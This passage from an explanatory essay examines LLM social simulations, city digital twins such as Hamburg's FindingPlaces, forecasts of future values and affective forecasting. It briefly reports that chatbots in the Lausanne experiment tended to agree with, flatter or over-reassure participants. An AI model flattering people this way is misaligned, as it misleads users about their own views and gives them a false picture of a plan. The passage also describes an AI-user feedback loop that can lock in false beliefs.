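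A simulation's results should also stay much the same when irrelevant details change. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told every player that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and varied only whether these instructions were written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, the layout changed the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The researchers ran each version 30 times, so someone who had tried only one layout would have had a statistically solid result without knowing that another layout reversed it.

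The same change moved another model's rate of cooperation by one point, so researchers can't assume that a particular model is stable or unstable without testing it. Ye and colleagues call such a test a robustness audit. Researchers vary the profiles, the memory, who talks to whom and the rules of the environment, and report which results held. An audit can show that a result was an accident of the set-up, but a result can pass and still be wrong, for example because every model in the simulation has the same excessive trust in government.

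Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that reproducing a pattern doesn't explain it, because many different processes can lead to the same pattern. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, though most people don't multiply that way. The sticks give the right product but don't help anyone predict which mistakes a tired schoolchild will make. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model that only reproduces a pattern can't test an intervention, because it contains nothing that corresponds to the causes the intervention would act on.

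That is a little too strong, because GPT-4 predicted the effects of unpublished experiments although nobody can say how. Zhao and colleagues allow that a purely predictive model may be good enough where researchers can check its predictions against what happened. GPT-4's predictions have been checked this way on American survey experiments, so it is reasonable to place some trust in them for the next such experiment, but much less reasonable to do so for the relocation of a town, where there is no comparable record. A council planning a relocation would want to see that the simulated residents leave for the same reasons as real people.

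Those reasons often have little to do with conversation. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), Li and Tao argue that many simulations treat society as a network of people exchanging messages, even though much of what people do depends on prices, rules and what a platform shows them. The effect of a buyout depends on the size of the offer, the terms of the mortgage, the length of the waiting list and the price of a house inland. If the simulation has no housing market, the agents have only a description of the buyout in a prompt, and they respond to its wording. The order in which agents act can also matter, as the limits on moving did in the Chicago simulation.

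### What each use requires

Defenders of the method accept many of these criticisms. In a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued that problems such as bias and lack of diversity are tractable, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Park's results have improved since then, which supports the first claim. On seven of the eight distortions he measured, richer information about people closed roughly half of the gap between simulations based on demographics and real people. The exception was that simulated people play economic games too rationally. Whether a simulation is good enough depends on its use, and Ye and colleagues likewise argue that stronger claims need stricter audits.

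A council that only wants ideas from a simulation doesn't need it to be accurate. If a simulated resident asks what will happen to the cemetery, and nobody had thought of that, the council can go and find out. The builder should still check that an idea doesn't depend on one wording of the prompt or one model. The council also shouldn't assume a problem doesn't exist just because no simulated resident raised it, since simulated people vary less than real people and their complaints probably do too.

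Ranking policies demands much more. The order should stay the same across different models, layouts, schedules and reasonable assumptions about the town. If "build up" beats "hold the line" when the profiles are paragraphs but loses when they are bullet points, the ranking depends on how GPT-5.2 responds to formatting, and the council has learned nothing about Delta. The simulation should also have ranked similar policies correctly in the past, and more accurately than a cheap alternative such as asking a few experts. Preferably, the results of those policies came out after the model's training ended. A bias that raises every option by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, but one that favors some options can. For example, excessive trust in government would help a buyout, which relies on residents believing the council's promises, more than a dike, which works whether or not they believe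 in it.

To predict the size of an effect, a simulation needs to be combined with real measurements of the same kind of effect in the same kind of population. The preprint *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated subjects unreliable as substitutes for people, and mainly studies other uses for a model's predictions. One possibility is to correct simulated answers with real ones. Suppose a simulation of 5,000 households in a town predicts that 60% would accept a buyout. The council also makes the offer to 200 randomly chosen households. The simulation had predicted that 62% of them would accept, but only 45% do. The simulation was 17 points too high for those 200, so the corrected estimate for the town is 60 − 17 = 43%. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a related approach, in which researchers combined simulated and real choices in two studies of what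 consumers want, and needed 25% to 80% less survey data as a result.

This kind of correction works for things that people can do or say now, but not for the later steps, in which neighbours see the empty houses, shops close and a new generation grows up inland. Some of those people don't exist yet, so researchers can't ask them. The nearest substitute is to simulate a town that went through a buyout decades ago and compare the results with what happened there, provided the model doesn't recognise the town.

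## Digital twins of cities and countries in public planning

A city's digital twin is usually built around a three-dimensional model of the ground, buildings and streets, whereas a generative social simulation starts with people. Traffic counters, river gauges, weather stations and electricity meters supply live data, and separate models calculate how a plan would change traffic, flooding, heat or energy use. Fraunhofer IESE's *Urban Digital Twin* presents such twins as a way to compare options in a form that even non-experts can follow.

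### From a proposal to a coloured map

Suppose a Delta resident proposes closing one of two parallel streets to cars and planting trees on it. An operator removes the street from the twin's road network and redraws it in the 3D model. The traffic model recalculates everyone's journeys, and the flood model may also run again, because soil absorbs more water than asphalt. The software then compares the results with the town as it is and colours each street by delay.

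Traffic models often use this formula for the time it takes to drive along a road:

t = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (v/c)⁴)

Here t₀ is the time on an empty road, v is the number of cars per hour and c is the road's capacity. If each street has a capacity of 800 cars per hour, carries 600, and takes four minutes to drive when empty, the journey now takes 4.2 minutes. If every driver moves to the remaining street, it will carry 1,200 cars per hour and the journey will take 7.0 minutes. If a quarter of the drivers start cycling or stay at home instead, it will carry 900 and the journey will take 5.0 minutes. If the map turns red at six minutes, the proposal fails when the model assumes that every driver moves, and passes when it assumes that a quarter stop driving.

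Engineers can calibrate the formula by adjusting its numbers until its results match measured travel times. They can do the same with a flood model after a storm, using water levels from the gauges. But this street has always been open, so no sensor has recorded what Delta's drivers do when it is closed, and more live data would only show what they do while it is open. The council would learn more by closing the street for a month and counting cars.

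The behavioural part of a twin is often this thin or missing. Gesa Ziemer, who directs the City Science Lab at HafenCity University Hamburg, told Intergeo in 2021 that most twins model traffic, logistics or infrastructure, and that her lab wanted to add the social side.

### National programmes and tax models

The larger programmes also concentrate on physical things. The European Commission's Destination Earth began with one twin for extreme weather and another for adaptation to climate change. Virtual Singapore is a detailed 3D model of the whole city-state. The UK's National Digital Twin programme set out to connect many separate twins by getting their owners to share data in compatible forms. The main users of all three are officials, engineers and scientists. Better flood warnings may benefit the public without giving people a say in which policies the experts simulate.

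Tax and benefit microsimulation has no map, but governments have used it for decades. The program holds records of a representative sample of households, including their incomes and family types. It applies the tax rules to each household before and after a proposed change, and adds up the differences:

change in revenue = Σ wᵢ × (new taxᵢ − old taxᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is the number of real households that household i stands for. Suppose a sample of 1,000 households represents 40,000 in Delta, so each has a weight of 40. To pay for a dike, the council considers a new property tax under which 300 of the sampled households would pay \$200 more a year and the other 700 would pay \$50 less. The tax would raise 40 × (300 × 200 − 700 × 50) = \$1,000,000 a year. The council could also check whether the 300 were mostly rich or mostly retired.

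A program can apply tax rules almost exactly because they are written down. But the basic calculation, like the traffic model, leaves out how people respond. It assumes that nobody moves away or works less because of the tax. Economists can partly correct for this with estimates from past reforms, which are far more common than past relocations of towns. Anyone can simulate their own reforms online with PolicyEngine, where Ghenis works.

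### Housing refugees in Hamburg

In early 2016, Hamburg expected about 79,000 refugees and was short of places to house them. The city had been choosing sites without its usual public consultation, and residents filed about 40 lawsuits in response. According to Forced Migration Review's *Urban planning for refugee housing*, the city won nearly all of them, but the lawsuits delayed many sites by six to 18 months. Interviews with planners suggested that the city then deliberately put more housing in poorer neighbourhoods, where it expected fewer legal challenges.

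Larson and Noyman recall in *Shifting Priorities, Finding Places* that the mayor, Olaf Scholz, joked that they might solve the problem with their "magic LEGO". Their group at MIT had developed CityScope, a table with a projected map on which people test plans by moving plastic bricks. Scholz later asked HafenCity University and MIT to adapt it so that residents could help find sites. His office gave them three months for the project, which they called FindingPlaces.

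*FindingPlaces* (Noyman, Holtz and colleagues, 2017) describes 34 two-hour workshops in which nearly 400 people looked for refugee housing sites between May and July 2016. A map of the whole city showed existing and planned refugee housing, next to a counter of the 20,000 places still to be found. Each group then zoomed in on parts of one district, where public land was coloured yellow, orange or red depending on how unsuitable it seemed. When someone put a marker on a parcel, a screen displayed its size, the planning restrictions and an estimate of how many people it could house.

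The group discussed the parcel, and the arguments for and against it appeared on the screen. To propose the parcel, they put a brick representing between 40 and 1,500 places on the transparent tabletop. Cameras underneath read the brick's colour code, software matched it to the parcel, and the counter went down.

The table displayed restrictions and added up places, but it didn't predict how a new site would affect a school, a bus route or relations between neighbours. HafenCity University Hamburg's *Sought, found. The results of the area search* lists more complex "what-if" questions as something to add later.

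City officials checked every proposal and published their reasons online within about two weeks. Most proposals didn't survive:

| Stage | Sites | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in the workshops | 161 | almost 24,000 |
| Passed the city's first check | 44 | about 6,500 |
| Recommended for building | 6 | about 750 |

Almost three quarters of the sites failed the first check, mostly because the land was already in use or building there would have conflicted with a park or playground. Some participants may have proposed these places knowingly, since they debated whether a growing city still had room for golf courses, and whether people really used a given park or only walked through it. But so many rejections also suggest that the colours left out much of what decided whether the city could build. The team had reduced 30 criteria to three colours because a map showing all 30 would have been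 unreadable, and had put the details on screens beside the table. HafenCity University reports hardly any comprehension problems, while Noyman and colleagues write that non-experts had trouble understanding the planning content and navigating the satellite images.

It is unclear how many of the six sites the city built on. At the end of September 2016, when only five had been recommended, HafenCity University said they were in preliminary planning. That is hard to reconcile with Larson and Noyman's statement, about nine months after a referendum in late 2015, that construction was already under way at "several" sites.

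The workshops therefore influenced where the city planned to build only about 4% of the places it was looking for. A bigger change came from outside the workshops. In July 2016, the month they ended, the city promised 13 residents' groups that it would house no more than 300 refugees on any one site. The groups had organised against a plan to house about 3,000 people at a single site in each district.

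URBACT's *Finding places* (2017), an entry in a collection of good practices for cities, calls the 44 sites the project's "final success" and claims that the project changed the general attitude of Hamburg's citizens towards refugees. Participants made up about 0.02% of the population, and nobody compared their attitudes with those of similar people who did not take part. Noyman and colleagues claim, more believably, that discussions were mostly calm and that hostile comments faded once people talked about specific sites.

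This calm may have come partly from the task. Workshop participants discussed where the housing should go, so anyone who rejected one parcel had to consider where else to build. Several said that the city should convert empty buildings or use private land, but no brick represented these options. Some participants suspected that officials had manipulated the data, or called the whole process "faked" participation. In a dissertation on three digital planning projects in Hamburg, Thoneick (2024) argues that such efforts often fall short of their promises to share agency.

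FindingPlaces had a lasting effect on how Hamburg consults people. Ziemer's lab and the city developed it into DIPAS, a system that lets residents comment on new developments from home or at a CityScope table.

### Herrenberg and The Hague

Herrenberg, a small city near Stuttgart, has a twin closer to the full definition. *Urban digital twins for smart cities and citizens* (Dembski, Wössner and colleagues, 2020) describes how it combines a 3D model with simulations of wind and of how people move around. Residents could also use a phone app to report how they felt in particular places, or where they regularly noticed traffic jams and pollution. Few twins try to map people's impressions, though this one includes only those of people who install the app.

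GIM International's *How Digital Twins Can Help Design Cities of the Future* reports that the team took the twin to events around the city, and about 1,000 people explored it in virtual reality. This shows that people were curious about the twin, but not that it changed the city's planning.

Residents of The Hague had more power over the redesign of a public park, which van Leeuwen, Hermans and colleagues (2018) studied. Residents used 3D models to create three competing designs, and 1,302 people from the neighbourhood then voted on them. Some voters viewed the designs through virtual reality headsets, which increased their engagement and how much they remembered. The headsets did not change the accuracy of their memories, their confidence in their choice or the outcome of the vote. The residents' influence came from the co-design and the ballot, and they would have had it with paper drawings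 too.

### Who takes part and what they learn

Anyone could register for FindingPlaces, but only online, and participants had to travel to the university in the HafenCity district. Of the participants, 117 came from Altona and 13 from Bergedorf. Noyman and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias. They don't mention any refugees taking part, who would have known things that the table didn't show. In conversations reported by Forced Migration Review, refugees said they preferred dense areas with jobs, housing and people they already knew. The city had housed 712 people on a construction site twenty minutes from public transport.

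Earlier tests of CityScope measured participation more than judgement. In one, people from MIT worked on a planning problem with either pen and paper or the CityScope table. Those at the table were more active and reached a shared understanding of the plan more quickly. At workshops on bus routes in Boston, participants reported learning "a great deal". But the tools didn't record which route or street layout anyone preferred, so planners couldn't have acted on those preferences.

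Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, ran a randomised experiment using a 3D scan of central Lausanne. They asked 200 people, most living in Britain, to imagine being citizens of a city that planned to add bike lanes, trees and benches to a street and remove parking spaces. One group read a web page with pictures, while the other watched narrated 360-degree videos moving along the street, with the same facts attached to landmarks.

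When asked what they remembered, the video group wrote an average of 22 words, against 16 for the other group, and got more of the numbers right. Approval was almost the same, at 97% and 95%. With approval this high, the experiment could hardly have detected a persuasive effect, and Hausladen and colleagues say that a real test would need a more divisive project. The real plan for Lausanne seems to have been divisive enough, since newspaper readers' comments on it were almost entirely negative. Neither the commenters nor the experiment's participants, who were paid volunteers in another country, are a representative sample of the people who park there.

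When asked about the plan's section on trees, people who had read the web page more often recalled the loss of parking, while those who had watched the video focused more on the environmental benefits. Similarly, the two films of life after a managed retreat presented the same facts but left different impressions. A council that tested only how much residents remembered would have missed the difference in what they remembered and concluded that the video was better.

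After seeing the material, participants could question a chatbot about it. Their most common specific concern was who would pay. The material omitted cost and timing because the researchers had modelled it on the city's consultation documents, which also left them out. The researchers knew from pilot runs that people would ask about these, so they gave the chatbot the answers in advance. A second chatbot encouraged people to reflect on the plan. Eight participants complained, without being asked, that the chatbots tended to agree with them, flatter them or reassure them too much.

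### What a precise picture leaves out

Critics of these tools often say that a precise picture makes a contested plan look settled. In a detailed image of Delta behind a higher dike, the water level might come from a calibrated model, the number of cars from a guess and the children on the bicycle path from an artist, but all of them look equally definite. A resident may then argue about where the benches go instead of whether to build the dike, even though that is still undecided.

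Defenders reply that residents can change the assumptions in an interactive twin, which they can't do with a drawing. That is a good reply if the assumptions they can change are the ones that matter. Delta's planners could give residents a slider for the share of drivers who stop driving, and they would see the journey time change from seven minutes to five. In Hamburg, participants could change the location and size of a site, but not the target of 20,000, the restriction to public land or the rules behind the colours. Noyman and colleagues themselves warn that suggestive colours could steer a discussion. (Who should decide which options appear at all is the subject of a later section.)

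A map can't show everything residents care about. A major concern in the Hamburg workshops was a fair distribution of refugees between districts. A twin can display the number in each district, but someone has to decide whether fairness means equal numbers, numbers in proportion to population, or fewer in districts that already have more poverty. Belonging is even harder to map. The workshops drew on what people knew from jogging, walking the dog or taking children to school, such as which parks their neighbours used. A map could record that knowledge once someone shared it, but a park that matters to people who didn't attend will still appear as empty green space.

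### Adding simulated residents

Several teams are now trying to fill the behavioural gap with language models. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) places 196,608 synthetic residents in individual buildings in a model of Higashihiroshima, Japan. To save money, the team collects a language model's decisions in advance and stores them in tables for the simulation to use. The team checked the population against the census and used mobile-phone data to examine how far residents commute. They leave calibrated forecasts of traffic, evacuations and policies to future work.

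*CityReal* (2026) compares the places its simulated people visit in Shibuya, a district of Tokyo, with the places that are popular in reality. It predicts popularity better than an earlier system, partly because its simulated people have limited money and can't all go to the most fashionable places. But it measures real popularity by Google Maps ratings, and a small restaurant can have excellent ratings but few visitors.

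Other researchers use the language model for a smaller part of the simulation. *Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (2026) describes workflows in which the model writes a rough daily schedule for each person and conventional software assigns the destinations, routes and travel times. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) keeps a conventional transport model and uses the language model to adjust it. For Delta's closed street, this would mean keeping the formula for travel time and using the language model to estimate how many people would stop driving. This is the right use of the language model, but its estimate would still be a guess until somebody closed the street and counted the drivers.

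Simulated residents can also take part in the planning itself. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a system in which language models play a planner and residents who negotiate over land use. In another, simulated residents live with a plan and are then interviewed about it, and the system uses their answers to revise it. This could help a council find problems before it shows a draft to anyone, but it would be a poor substitute for consultation, because simulated people disagree with each other too little and can't organise against a plan or delay it in court. Hamburg's residents got their limit of 300 by organising against the city's plan, after others had gone to court and held it up for 18 months.

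## Asking simulated future people what they value

Most of the people who will live with Delta's choice in 2100 haven't been born, so they can't object to it, whereas Hamburg's residents could go to court over a plan they disliked. Researchers can use language models to stand in for these future people in two ways. They can forecast the distribution of future opinions, such as the share of Americans who will approve of something in 2050, or they can prompt a model to speak as a person living in 2100 and judge what people are doing now. A later survey can check the forecast. The simulated person also gives reasons, but nobody can check her opinions for decades.

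### Forecasting survey answers

Ghenis's proposal to align AI with projected values depends on whether language models can forecast values. To test this, he used General Social Survey results going back to 1972. He chose questions on subjects such as same-sex relations, marijuana, abortion and trust in other people, and calculated the share of respondents who gave the more liberal answer in each year. He then gave a model the past percentages and asked it to predict a later one.

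In the cleanest test, GPT-4o had to play a social scientist in 2021 and predict the results for 2024. Its training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 interviews began. The book *Society in Silico* reports the average errors over 17 questions, in percentage points:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8 |
| Extending the past trend in a straight line | 7.2 |
| Predicting the average of all past years | 10.6 |

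Language models beat the straight-line baseline by a factor of 1.5. The factor of 2.2 that Ghenis claims over statistical baselines is true only of the last row, the average of all past years, which is a poor prediction for anything that has risen for decades.

The table also leaves out the obvious baseline, a prediction that nothing would change over the three years. On the six questions for which the preprint gives both 2021 and 2024 results, repeating the 2021 figure would have missed by an average of 3.3 points. Those six may not be typical of all 17, but GPT-4o may well have done no better than that baseline.

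In a longer test, an older model started from 2010 and predicted 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figures. But its training data ran to September 2021, so the data probably covered most of the changes it was supposed to predict. The test also used only questions on which opinion had moved in the past, which favours any method that predicts movement.

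The most striking error was on same-sex relations. GPT-4o predicted that 69% of Americans would call them "not wrong at all" in 2024, with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%. The survey found 55%. The book describes this as a fall from 72% in 2022, but the preprint, which uses the survey's cumulative data file, gives 62% for 2021 and 61% for 2022. On the preprint's figures, acceptance fell by about 6 points in two years, not 17. About half of GPT-4o's error came from missing this fall, and the other half from predicting a rise.

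Some of the movement may come from the survey's switch from face-to-face interviews to a mainly online method, since people may answer sensitive questions more candidly online. But at least part of the reversal was probably real. Ghenis reports that the survey used the same mainly online method in 2022 and 2024, so the switch can't easily explain a fall between those years. He also cites other surveys that found declining support for gay rights.

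Ghenis treats the fall as a short interruption of a 48-year rise, and projects 80% acceptance in 2100, with an 80% interval of 69% to 91%. The 11-point margin on either side is smaller than the error in the three-year forecast. The model's original 80% intervals contained only 59% of the 2024 results. He widened them to fit those results, so the corrected intervals haven't been tested on other data.

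He bases his long-run projection partly on income. In 2024, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter, so he suggests that acceptance would grow if AI made everybody richer. He concedes that income may not cause the difference. Generational change doesn't support the projection either, because acceptance fell by 10 points among people under 30, at least as much as in any older group. The reversal may have been noise, but if we treat every failed forecast as noise around a long trend, no survey in the near future could show that the trend has ended.

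### Speaking as a future person

A developer can simulate a resident of 2100 by telling a language model when and where the resident lives, what has happened since our time, and perhaps what her life is like. The user then asks her whether Delta chose well.

Most systems researchers have tested simulate the user's own future self instead. *Future You* (2024) describes a system that asks about a person's life and goals, uses GPT-3.5 to invent memories for a 60-year-old version of them, and lets them chat with that version. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), participants spend five minutes describing their job, home, personality and daily life three years ahead, and the model plays that future self. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), people facing a major decision can talk with an aged, photorealistic version of themselves for each of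 two options, plus a third option based on their goals and values.

These conversations may help someone think about a decision. But if a participant writes that she hopes to be a calm, successful architect and the model then praises architecture, she has learned nothing about whether she will like it. (AI-written letters from a future child, covered in a later section, use the same technique.)

Developers can't check a simulation of people in 2100 against survey answers, as they can with a simulation of living people. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, describes telling four models which country to answer for, then comparing their answers to 101 questions with those of real people in 13 countries.

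### The circularity objection

The main objection to simulated future people is that they only repeat the present back to us. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The simulated person's verdict depends on the model's training text, the prompt and the scenario.
2. These contain present values and present guesses about the future.
3. So the verdict isn't independent evidence of what future people will value.

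The first premise is true, though it omits the later training in which developers teach a model how to answer. The scenario alone may determine the verdict. Delta's future residents will probably approve of whichever choice shaped the town they grew up in, so a prompt that describes a woman from a pleasant inland town largely ensures that she will favour retreat.

The second premise is only partly true. Training text also includes old novels, court rulings and decades of surveys, so it records how values have changed as well as what they are now. It also contains unpopular opinions, some of which may spread. A model could in principle learn that opinions on one subject tend to follow opinions on another, or that rapid change often provokes a backlash. GPT-4o didn't predict the backlash of 2024, but nothing about its training text made such a prediction impossible.

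A forecast doesn't have to be independent of present information to be evidence about the future, since every forecast is made from information available now. A barometer measures only today's air pressure, but a falling reading is evidence of rain tomorrow because people have compared many past readings with the weather that followed. A simulated person of 2100 has no such record of earlier verdicts that turned out to be right.

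The conclusion does hold in another sense. Suppose that 60% of Delta's residents favour retreat, and a model that has read their survey answers produces a resident of 2100 who favours it too. If the council treats this as testimony from the future, it counts its present residents' views twice. So the objection shows that a simulated person cannot testify about the future, but it leaves open whether a model can forecast it.

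Another possible use of simulated future people needs no forecast. A simulated resident might point out that the council has promised to count future people's interests equally, but its fund for repairing the dike runs out in 2070. The council can check this today by reading its own promises and accounts. Learning what their present commitments imply can give people a good reason to change their minds, and the reason is just as good whether they learn it from a simulated resident or an accountant.

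### Testing models on the past

If a model were trained only on text written before a certain date, researchers could ask it to predict moral changes that have happened since. This would give value forecasting a track record, which it currently lacks.

In an early attempt, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (*ProgressGym*, 2024) further trained Llama 3 models on text from each of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st. Each century's model then answered a questionnaire covering 19 aspects of morality and worldview, and the researchers used its answers as a proxy for the values of the time.

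The researchers stepped an AI through the centuries and compared ways of training it. One way was to copy the current century's preferences. Others tried to predict the next century or two. If the 17th-century model preferred answer B to answer A and the 18th-century model preferred A, a straight line would predict a stronger preference for A in the 19th. A more complicated version fitted a curve instead. The score rewarded similarity to later centuries, with a maximum of 45. These are the best scores for each approach under two standard training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO):

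| Approach | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the current century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Extend a straight line | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Extend a curve | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Prediction helped with one training method and slightly hurt with the other. Copying the current century without predicting anything scored highest overall. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory".

The historical models also showed modern influence. Llama 3's original training included huge amounts of modern text, and another modern model had put the old documents used in its extra training into modern English. When the researchers asked the 13th-century model about God and the King, it answered that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a subject of Henry III. On some parts of the questionnaire, models from all nine centuries gave similar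 answers. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the modern text that all the models were trained on could produce the same result.

A better test needs a model trained from scratch on old text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that asking a modern model to play a person from 1930 and ignore later events doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of them. Several models trained on old text now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists examples whose text ends between 1875 and 1930, the largest of which is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930.

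But few tests of these models have addressed moral change. Talkie's developers measured how surprising descriptions of later historical events were to the model, according to the software developer Simon Willison. *A Language Model from 1913* compares how well each model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. A model could do well on both tests and still fail to predict that people would come to accept same-sex relations.

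Yakura and colleagues asked 240 participants to guess how either Talkie, a model trained on historical text, or GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations. Afterwards, those who had dealt with Talkie were less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. The researchers warn that such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed, and the two models differed in much more than the dates of their training text. Still, interacting with a model of the past seems able to change people's views. A simulated person from 2100 might also change them, even though there are no records from that time to base her on.

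Even a good test on old text would have gaps. Few people in 1900 published anything, and *Chronologic* (2026) notes that a model of texts may not be a model of their writers' minds. Researchers also know how history turned out, so they might test a model trained on old text only on famous moral changes such as votes for women. A model that always predicts liberalisation would then score well. To avoid this, they would have to include opinions that stayed the same, reversed or became harsher. Some changes also depend on concepts that nobody had yet. *ProgressGym* identifies this as a basic problem for extrapolation, because extending trends in existing opinions doesn't produce new ideas.

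### When the verdict becomes training text

If people adopt the opinions of simulated future people, they will express those opinions in articles, posts and survey answers. Developers will train later models on that text, and the people those models simulate may express the same opinions more firmly.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of a general version of this loop. One AI and a group of users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user has some evidence of her own and tells the AI what she thinks. The AI combines everyone's opinions and reports the result. Each user then treats the report as new evidence, although part of it is her own opinion. Her confidence grows, the AI learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

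The outcome depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. If there are N − 1 users, the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, the group becomes confident of a false answer when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and everyone eventually reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4 and the group locks in an error, however much evidence each user collects. Real people may give each other less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

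The researchers then simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's beliefs. In every case the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But language models played both the people and the authority, and simulated people already disagree less than real people do.

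The team also analysed 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion began to fall faster when new versions of the model arrived. Over the whole period, though, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Within individual heavy users, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the data don't establish it.

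*ProgressGym* proposes training AI on predicted future values so that it doesn't lock in today's mistakes. But a widely used forecast could instead lock in a guess about the future, and a later survey might confirm the guess because people had believed it. Models trained only on old text offer a partial check, since nothing written after their cutoff can influence them, but they contain no information about the circumstances in which people now have to choose.

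### Living people in the role

Japan's Future Design movement, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped to found, gives living people the same role. In the town of Yahaba, some groups of residents planned as if they were living there in 2060, and others spoke for the present. The present-day groups concentrated on problems the town already had, while the 2060 groups were more willing to take on difficult, long-term projects. Many of the 2060 groups' proposals were included in a joint plan.

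This suggests that playing the role changes what people ask for, but not that the real residents of 2060 will agree with them. The players also imagine the future from present knowledge, so the circularity objection applies to them just as much. They may have acted as they thought a responsible future person should.

Future Design has a different advantage because its players live in the town, know things about it that no model has been trained on, and will pay for part of whatever they propose. If playing a resident of 2060 persuades a woman to accept higher water bills, a voter has changed her mind, and her neighbours can ask her why. If a language model simulating that resident generates a response in favour of higher bills, no one has agreed to pay them. A council could use a model to supply facts and awkward questions while residents play the future people.

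### Whether a correct forecast would have authority

Even if all these problems were solved and a council knew exactly what people would value in 2100, that might not tell it what to value now. Ghenis's preprint gives such forecasts no authority of their own. He calls it paternalistic to use predicted preferences to override people's present choices, and would prohibit doing so without a democratic mandate.

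The 2024 survey shows why he is right. If someone in 2021 had known for certain that acceptance of same-sex relations would fall from 62% to 55% within three years, that knowledge would have given her no reason to become less accepting herself. The long rise before the fall is no reason to become more accepting either. People who call that rise progress do so because they think acceptance is right, and they have to defend that view with arguments about how gay people deserve to be treated.

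A forecast could carry more weight if there were good reason to think that people would change their minds by learning facts and reflecting well, as in the theories of idealised values discussed earlier. Establishing that would require studying how they changed their minds, which a percentage for 2100 doesn't show.

Future people's preferences can also matter even if those people aren't moral experts. If Delta's residents in 2100 will badly miss the beach, that counts against destroying it now, just as it would if people alive today would miss it. The council should take this loss into account even if it thinks those future residents will be wrong about nearly everything else.

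## Whether previews correct mistaken predictions of feeling

If the council is to account for how much Delta's residents will miss the beach, it has to predict their feelings, and people often mispredict even their own. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. *Affective Forecasting*, a review chapter, divides such a prediction into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. The best-documented errors are in predicting strength and duration.

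If previews reduced these errors in predicting feelings, that would be a good reason to show people previews before they choose. It would also support the argument that vivid knowledge removes ignorance, at least for changes less radical than the transformative experiences Paul describes.

### How predictions of feeling go wrong

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings. In 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied a university housing lottery. Students predicted that their dormitory assignment would greatly affect their happiness a year later, but by then those in desirable and undesirable dormitories were almost equally happy. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) reports that the gap between predicted and reported feelings was about one standard deviation.

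One cause is the focusing illusion, which is giving too much weight to whatever one is thinking about. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated the life of a student who shared their values and interests but attended another of the universities. Students in the two regions were almost equally satisfied with their own lives, differing by 0.01 points. But Midwesterners predicted that Californians would be more satisfied by 0.57 points, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64.

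The students were right that Californians liked their weather more. Satisfaction with winter weather differed by about four points. But they were wrong to assume that this would matter much to overall life satisfaction. Midwesterners still minded the cold, but they apparently didn't think about it when they judged their lives, even if the researchers had told them that the survey was about climate. The study compared different people in different places, so it doesn't show how moving would affect any one of them.

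Another cause is that people forget they will get used to things. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that someone who tries to imagine *being* paraplegic may instead imagine *becoming* paraplegic, and so judge many years by the first few weeks. They asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia were in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated 32% good moods and 43% bad, while those who had a friend or relative with paraplegia estimated 53% good and 20% bad, probably because they had seen many ordinary days that the others didn't think to imagine.

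People don't adapt to everything. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas reported two large studies that followed people over time and found that long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in well-being. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) argues that people underestimate the importance of conditions that are hard to adapt to and hard to imagine, most likely mental illness and chronic pain. A preview that corrected for adaptation by assuming everyone would be fine after a year would underestimate these lasting effects.

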